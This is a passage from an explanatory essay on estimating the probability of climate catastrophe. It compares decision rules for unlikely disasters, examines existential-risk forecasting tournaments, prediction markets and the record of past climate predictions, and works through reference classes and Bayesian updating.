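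Five halvings would leave people with 3% of today's income, which is close to bare survival. Beyond that, the calculation depends on how likely extinction is and how bad people think it would be, and a damage function fitted to small losses can't provide either number. An analysis should therefore show the result under several assumptions about the worst outcomes. Shirley and Swanson (2025), in a working paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, take a step in this direction by combining damage estimates with a range of temperature forecasts to produce a distribution of possible changes in output in 2100.

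### When tiny probabilities dominate a calculation

The same difficulty arises wherever someone multiplies a very small probability by an enormous harm. Suppose a campaigner claims that a new food additive has a one in a trillion chance of ending humanity and so preventing the lives of ten thousand trillion future people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, more than many real diseases kill in a year. But nobody measured that probability, and someone else could claim with equal justification that banning the additive has the same chance of ending humanity. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger talks Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising an absurdly large reward.

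Nordhaus's replies help here too. His condition on the tail can be used to test the claim, since the probability should fall faster than the claimed harm grows. Without specific evidence, a claim of a thousand times more deaths should be more than a thousand times less likely, or people could make any cause look urgent by adding zeros. Limiting how much harm the calculation can count also stops the mugging, but near the limit, doubling the number of victims hardly changes the result, which many people find unacceptable.

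The 1% chance of five degrees of warming by 2100 comes from measured physics and published emissions paths. It is about as large as an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident, so taking it seriously requires no special rule for unlikely disasters. The guess of 1 in 10,000 for extinction or permanent collapse is harder to weigh, because much of it rests on chains of events that nobody has observed.

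### Four rules compared

Decision rules for unlikely disasters are easier to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose a city with $100 billion of wealth must choose between a sea wall that protects against 1.5 metres of sea level rise and one that protects against two metres but costs $1 billion more. The sea has a 2% chance of rising by more than 1.5 metres by 2100, and if it does, the lower wall will fail and the city will lose $40 billion.

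| Rule | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value: compare average losses | Lower wall, since 2% of $40 billion is $0.8 billion | Speculative numbers can dominate the result |
| Probability floor: ignore risks below a set chance | Lower wall if the floor is 5%; no answer if it is 1% | The floor is arbitrary |
| Precaution: do not wait for certainty before preventing serious harm | Probably the taller wall | Does not limit the cost |
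| Worst-case planning: make the worst outcome as mild as possible | Taller wall | Ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is |

Weighting large losses more heavily changes the result of an expected-value calculation. If each halving of wealth hurts twice as much as the last, the 2% risk is as bad as a certain loss of about $1.3 billion, and the taller wall is worth building. This weighted calculation is the most defensible starting point because it uses both the probability and the size of the loss.

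A probability floor, below which risks are ignored, protects against Pascal's mugging, but its results depend on how people divide up the risk. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction by 2100 is roughly 1 in 750,000 per year. With a floor of 1 in 100,000, a government would ignore the risk if it assessed each year separately, but not if it assessed the whole period to 2100. Similarly, a thousand separate risks could each fall below the floor while their total was far above it.

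Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 United Nations climate convention, countries should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. This is a good answer to someone who wants proof before doing anything, but it does not help to choose between two actions that both carry risks. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could prevent extreme warming, but it could also disrupt rainfall or start a conflict, so precaution can be an argument for or against it.

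Worst-case planning is even less sensitive to cost. The city would choose the taller wall even if it cost an extra $39 billion and the chance of needing it were one in a million. It would also have to justify stopping at two metres. The rule works best when protection is cheap, or when nobody can give even a rough probability.

The city can often avoid the disagreement. Suppose it could spend $0.1 billion on stronger foundations for the lower wall and raise the wall later if the sea rose quickly. The average cost, including a 2% chance of paying another $1 billion, would be $0.12 billion, well below the $0.8 billion average loss. Every rule except one with a high probability floor would favour this plan. Waiting works for sea level because the rise takes decades and people can track it. It would work much less well against a war or a sudden failure of several harvests, which might give governments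 only months to react.

### Planning for the worst without predicting it

Kemp's group appeals to prudent risk management in *Climate Endgame*, and the sea wall example shows why that can be sound advice about an outcome nobody expects. Prudence is a reason to prepare for the outcome, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down, but it is not evidence that the outcome will happen.

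A forecaster who raises the probability of a disaster to make people take it seriously causes them to count the harm twice. If the city's scientists reported 10% instead of 2%, the average loss would appear to be $4 billion, and the city might pay $3 billion for a wall whose protection was worth about $1 billion. That would leave less money for hospitals and for shelters from the heatwaves that are already killing people. If residents learned that the figure was inflated, they would also have a reason to distrust the next warning.

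Rounding a 1% chance down to zero is as much a mistake as exaggerating it, because people who use a forecast have different things at stake and the forecaster cannot know all of them. A farmer choosing seed for next spring can ignore a small chance of five degrees of warming by 2100, but an engineer designing a nuclear waste store on the coast has to consider it. Central banks can use a severe damage estimate to test whether lenders would survive such losses, provided they do not present it as the loss they expect.

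## What forecasts and past predictions show about judging long-run catastrophe

The guess of 1 in 10,000 for extinction or permanent collapse is based on a few authors' arguments. Larger groups have also made numerical estimates of such risks, and many old temperature projections and predictions of disaster can now be compared with what happened.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, recruited 169 people. Eighty were experts on a particular threat or on existential risk in general, and 89 were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Everyone first forecast alone, then argued in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's written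 case and could revise its answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute paid forecasters for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. Questions about events as far off as 2100 would not resolve in time to award prizes, so for those it paid people for how well they predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts, using the five-year definition of a global catastrophe and counting a population below 5,000 as extinction.

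| Outcome by 2100, from any cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction | 6% | 1% |

Four months of argument hardly changed either group's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people seek evidence that confirms their view when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. Participants most worried about artificial intelligence (AI) made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

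Neither median represents its profession well. Commenters on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that people who were better at guessing others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. That favours the lower figures if people with this skill also make more accurate long-run forecasts, which nobody has shown. The superforecasters' advantage in guessing also came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

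### What it asked about climate

The tournament's climate questions covered global temperature, the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the amount of carbon dioxide that machines capture from the air, and the share of electricity from wind and solar. The median forecast for warming in 2100 was 2.6 degrees among superforecasters and 2.55 among experts, although the two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed sixfold.

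No question specifically covered extinction or global catastrophe caused by climate change. The tournament had separate questions on AI, nuclear weapons and natural hazards such as asteroids, and a later survey added pathogens. The 1% and 6% figures cover all causes, so neither is an estimate of the risk from climate change alone.

Subtracting the forecasts for other causes from the forecast for all causes doesn't give the climate share, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.1% for AI, 1.8% for pathogens and 0.05% for natural hazards, which add up to about 8%. The separate forecast for all causes was 9%, but the remaining percentage point is not a reliable estimate for climate change and everything else. If three forecasters each gave 3% to a different cause and nothing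 to the other two, the median for every cause would be zero, although all three expected a total of 3%.

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of a US government forecasting project, had 51 superforecasters answer 22 climate questions for *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022). Ten subject experts criticised their first answers. The group gave a 1% chance that climate change would be a necessary cause of human extinction by 2100, and 3% by 2300. "Necessary" here means that extinction would not have happened without climate change, even if a war or a virus killed the last people.

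The individual forecasts behind these headline figures varied widely. For 2100, almost all were between zero and 1%, with a median among them of 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000, but one person said 10%. For 2300, 21 of the 26 forecasters were between zero and 1%, with a median of 0.05%, while four gave 2% to 5% and one gave 55%. A plain average of the 26 forecasts for 2300 would be about 3%, and the 55% forecast alone would account for more than two percentage points of that.

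The quality of the written arguments also varied. Some superforecasters thought people would probably be living on other planets by 2100, which is a poor reason for a low estimate. Others gave weight to a runaway greenhouse effect like that on Venus, which human emissions are very unlikely to cause. The 1% figure is a fair summary of the group's entries, but the median, which is almost two thousand times lower, better represents the typical view.

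### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance given to the AI progress that occurred, four questions | 9.7% | 24.6% | It occurred |
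| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Yes, July 2025 |
| Hydrogen from renewable electricity, cost per kilogram, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes, 2024 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Both overestimated progress in these two climate technologies, the experts more so. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The four AI misses share one cause, a faster trend than people expected, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

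Individual participants easily beat members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though even it did not clearly beat the trend. For emissions and temperature, this is a reason to start from the trend and ask what would break it. This approach is much less helpful for disasters, because "nothing will change" looks accurate until a catastrophe happens.

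Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk. The most accurate quarter did not consistently give higher or lower chances of disaster than the least accurate. The superforecasters' underestimate of AI is therefore a good reason to distrust their AI forecasts, but a weak reason to raise their estimates of other risks. The experts did better on AI, but that does not show that their 6% estimate for extinction is right. Many more questions will resolve in 2030, including one on global temperature.

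### Forecasts on public platforms

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, the community estimated in 2026 that warming in 2100 would be 2.99 degrees, up from an earlier estimate of 2.67, according to the site's list of related questions. Forecasters on a separate question gave a 22% chance of 3.6 degrees by 2100. Fitting the same kind of curve as in the worked example to the 2.99 degree estimate and the 22% chance gives about a 1.6% chance of five degrees. This is rough because different people answered the two questions, but it is close to the earlier estimate of 1%.

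The forecasts for catastrophe agree much less. In 2024, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* showed a 30% chance that the population would fall by a tenth within five years before 2100, from any cause. Another question asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to climate change or geoengineering (deliberate attempts to cool the planet). The median in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) was 10%, with a range from 2% to 33%. At another time, Tamay's *Ragnarök* question had a median of 5% and an average of 18.5%. Multiplying 10%, 5% and 18.5% by 30% gives a chance of climate catastrophe of 3%, 1.5% and 5.6% respectively.

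*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the person who wrote these questions, uses forecasts from the same site but gives more weight to people with better track records. In September 2023, it put the chance of catastrophe from climate change or geoengineering at 0.00%, which after rounding could be anything below 1 in 20,000. The site's forecasts can therefore support an estimate above 5% or one close to zero, depending on whose forecasts one counts and how one averages them.

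Some Metaculus users suspect that answers are biased low because nobody will collect points after an extinction. A commenter on the post estimated a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance that a forecaster would be alive in 2100, Metaculus would still be running, and the forecaster would still care about the points. At those odds, the points give forecasters almost no incentive to cheat or to be careful.

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet with play money. Its *By 2050, how many degrees (C°) of global warming will there be* lists a related market with a 63% chance that at least a billion people will be alive if the world warms by five degrees by 2100. Taken literally, this implies a 37% chance that fewer than a billion people would be alive, down from about eight billion today. No study in the previous sections supports anything close to that. Markets like this usually return the bets if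 the condition isn't met, and warming will probably stay below five degrees, so a trader who thinks 37% is far too high gains almost nothing by correcting it.

### Why nobody can check a forecast for 2100

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. A single event a century away will have only one outcome, which will come too late to help anyone choose between forecasters.

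Even that outcome will be weak evidence about which forecasts were better. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a review by a blogger who puts the risk from AI much higher than the forecasters did, notes that if humanity is still here in 2100, people who gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI and people who gave 0.4% will both look right. The first group gave survival a 97% chance and the second 99.6%, so survival would favour the lower figure by only 1.03 to 1. For climate estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the ratio would be 1.0009 to 1.

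Telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk takes hundreds of cases. If 300 unrelated disasters each had a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be about 5%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be about 74%. Seeing none of the 300 happen would therefore be some evidence for the lower figure. Forecasts of catastrophe from five-degree warming can't be tested this way because there will never be 300 separate centuries of such warming to observe.

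People are also bad at expressing very small chances. In a public survey by the tournament's organisers, asking for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in a million") instead of a percentage lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, but nobody had tested it. Ezra Karger, who led the research, said in 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to get reliable forecasts of low-probability events from people. The tournament's 1% could therefore be far too high or too low.

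### Two track records

The other kind of evidence is how past predictions turned out. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. These were early climate model projections that gave both future temperatures and the forcing behind them, plus the main projections from the IPCC's first four assessments, and they were chosen without regard to their accuracy. Ten matched the warming that followed, four were too high and three too low. When the comparison allowed for differences between assumed and actual forcing, 14 matched.

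The 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues shows why that correction is fair. Its middle scenario projected warming roughly 50% faster than what occurred, mainly because methane and the gases that damage the ozone layer grew more slowly than the scenario assumed. The model was about right on how much warming a given forcing produces, and the error came from the separate step of predicting emissions.

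Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) later checked the warming projections that ExxonMobil's own scientists, who had no incentive to exaggerate, reported between 1977 and 2003. They found that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method. All of this evidence covers only about one degree of warming.

Predictions of environmental doom by a specific date have done far worse. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million in that decade. New varieties of wheat and rice were already spreading when the book came out, and India's wheat harvest grew by more than half between 1965 and 1970. In 1971 Ehrlich said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000.

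Most people learn about failed environmental predictions from collections of them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes most climate regulation, published one of the best known, *Wrong Again*, in 2019. Its compilers were looking for failures, so the list can't be used to estimate how often environmental warnings fail. It also includes a 1974 warning about damage to the ozone layer, which did not come true because it prompted governments to agree in 1987 to phase out the gases responsible. NASA scientists later calculated that without the ban, about two-thirds of the ozone would have gone by 2065.

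David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) assembled a fairer list in *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts*, with 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since 1970, including those whose dates had not yet arrived. By the end of 2020, 48 had expired without an apocalypse. The typical prediction put the apocalypse about 20 years away, regardless of when it was made. This list is also biased, because it leaves out warnings of serious but limited harm, some of which were right.

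### Whether failed predictions make the next one unlikely

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed by adding one to the number of past successes and dividing by the number of attempts plus two. With no successes in 48 predictions, the next one has a 1 in 50 chance of coming true, or 2%. The rule assumes separate, comparable trials, but many of the 48 were guesses about the same event with different dates. Still, the record doesn't prove that doom is impossible, and 2% is 200 times the 1 in 10,000 suggested earlier for extinction or permanent collapse.

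Failed predictions of apocalypse are mostly evidence about the people who made them. If a smoke alarm goes off at random, its owner should ignore it and judge the chance of fire from the wiring and the stove. In the same way, if writers announce the apocalypse every few years whatever the evidence, a new announcement should neither raise nor lower a forecaster's estimate. The estimate should still rest on physics, harvest data and the behaviour of governments.

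Ehrlich projected population growth but left out how farmers and plant breeders would respond. A forecast of mass starvation at five degrees makes the same mistake if it assumes farming methods will not change. The main disagreement is whether adaptation would keep up with so much warming, and past success in feeding a growing population does not settle it.

Predictions of extinction are also hard to judge because nobody survives to record a correct one. Rode said that truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure". Philosophers call this observer selection. If a hazard had a 30% chance per century of killing everyone on each of a thousand inhabited planets, and a 1% chance on each of another thousand, about 168 planets in the first group and 951 in the second would still have people after five centuries. Survivors in both groups would have the same historical record,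 in which the hazard had never killed everyone.

Philosophers disagree about what those historians should conclude. If they count their own survival as evidence, it favours the safe kind of planet by 5.7 to 1, but if they take it for granted, because they could not have observed anything else, their clean record is not evidence for either kind. Milan Ćirković and two colleagues argued in 2010 that observer selection hides past dangers, while Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that it does not. A cautious forecaster can give the clean record some weight, but less than they would give a run of 48 ordinary failed forecasts.

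Observer selection does little to explain why Ehrlich's famine predictions and most forecasts of collapse failed. If a third of humanity had starved in the 1970s, billions of people would have survived to confirm it.

### Choosing a reference class

A base rate is how often something has happened in a group of similar cases, called the reference class. For climate catastrophe, the choice of reference class affects the estimate more than the arithmetic does.

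| Reference class | Record | Chance by 2100 that it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year periods since the year 1 | None in about 405 clearly killed a tenth of humanity | About 4% for a global catastrophe of any kind |
| Years since our species appeared | About 300,000 without extinction | About 1 in 4,000 for extinction |
| Expired predictions of climate apocalypse | 0 of 48 came true | 2% for one new prediction |
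| Times people have lived through five degrees of warming | No cases | None |

The 4% comes from applying Laplace's rule to each of the 15 five-year periods left before 2100. It is sensitive to how we classify doubtful cases. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. If one of them included a five-year stretch that counted as a catastrophe, the figure would rise to about 7%, not far below the superforecasters' 9%.

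None of these reference classes is about climate change. Humans survived an ice age and sharp regional swings in climate, which shows that small, scattered groups can endure a lot. But those groups were hunter-gatherers who did not face nuclear weapons or depend on a few grain exporters. A sensible procedure is to start from the class that shares most of the causes in question, say how it differs from the case at hand, and adjust the estimate. If two reasonable classes give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, the final range should be at least that wide.

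### What can stand in for a track record

Researchers have tried several substitutes for checking long-range forecasts directly, including short-range indicators, which are events within a few years that would change the minds of people on both sides of a disagreement. Karger described a project with 22 people, some of whom put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 25% and others at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, the best indicator they found would be expected to close about one percentage point of the gap by 2030. Climate forecasters are better placed for the early steps toward catastrophe, because data on temperature, emissions and harvests come out every year. Trends in those data can show whether five degrees is becoming more likely, but not whether governments would keep functioning in that world.

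Conditional forecasts work well when the condition will be met soon. FAS's *Prepping for the Climate Tipping Points Tournament with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey* describes questions about how a policy would change the number of charging stations for electric cars. Anyone can see the answers a few years later. Good Judgment's superforecasters answered some conditional questions that will probably never resolve. If the world warmed by seven degrees by 2100, they thought there was a 55% chance that cereal yields per hectare would still be on their long-run upward trend, and a 35% chance that yields would be 5 tonnes or less, compared with 4.07 in 2020.

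That forecast is less optimistic than it sounds, because yield per hectare counts only the land that farmers still use. If farmers abandoned the worst-hit fields in the tropics, the average could rise while total production fell, as several of the forecasters pointed out. They also expected high food prices. The question would have been more useful if it had asked about total calories per person.

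Decomposition breaks a question into parts that are easier to judge. One of Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from each cause by 2100, then the share of those cases in which extinction would not happen without climate change.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Share needing climate change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
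| AI | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Natural hazards | 0.01% | 30% | 0.003% |
| Unknown causes | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Total | | | 0.048% |

The total is about 1 in 2,000, which lies inside the range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 suggested earlier. The table is useful because it makes the guesses visible. Raising the share for AI from 1% to 5% nearly doubles the estimated climate risk, to 0.088%, even though that share has little to do with the climate. The layout also makes it harder to count nuclear war twice.

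Agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The tournament and Good Judgment both drew on the same small community of superforecasters in the same summer, and many of the tournament's experts had ties to the effective altruism movement, as do most researchers who have published estimates. Despite using different methods, the groups agree on roughly three degrees of warming in 2100, which climate models also support. They disagree about catastrophe, which is a reason to report a wide range rather than a midpoint.

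### Updating on an alarming paper

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that warming will cause a global catastrophe by 2100, and a new paper reports that at three degrees of warming, failed harvests in several exporting countries would set off wars. The numbers that follow are invented, but the steps apply to any such paper.

1. Split the starting estimate according to whether the mechanism is real. Say there is a 10% chance that it is, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 5.5%, and a 90% chance that it isn't, in which case it is 0.5%. The average is 1%.
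2. Ask how likely a paper like this would be in each case. If the mechanism is real, a competent team might report it 80% of the time. If it isn't, a team with one dataset, many possible ways to analyse it and a journal that likes striking results might still report it 40% of the time.
3. Divide the two. The paper is twice as likely if the mechanism is real, so the odds go from 1 to 9 up to 2 to 9, or 18%.
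4. Average again. The chance of catastrophe is now about 1.4%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance the mechanism is real | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paper | none | 10% | 1.0% |
| One statistical study | 2 | 18% | 1.4% |
| One study with several methods, open data and an analysis plan fixed in advance | 8 | 47% | 2.9% |
| The stronger study, then an independent team confirms it with other data | 32 | 78% | 4.4% |
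| One statistical study, then an independent team fails to confirm it | 0.5 | 5% | 0.8% |

Newspaper coverage of a study does not change its likelihood ratio, and neither does a second paper that reuses its data. The retracted *Nature* study of economic damage shows the risk of revising a forecast too far at once, since anyone who had adopted its original figure had to abandon it. Forecasters should also check whether their starting estimate already includes the finding, as it often does when a paper makes a long-standing concern among researchers more precise.

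The same method applies to reassuring results. If a competent team looks for the mechanism and does not find it, the figures in the second step imply that the estimated chance of catastrophe should fall from 1% to about 0.7%. Papers reporting such results seldom make the news, so a forecaster who relies on headlines will tend to only raise the estimate.
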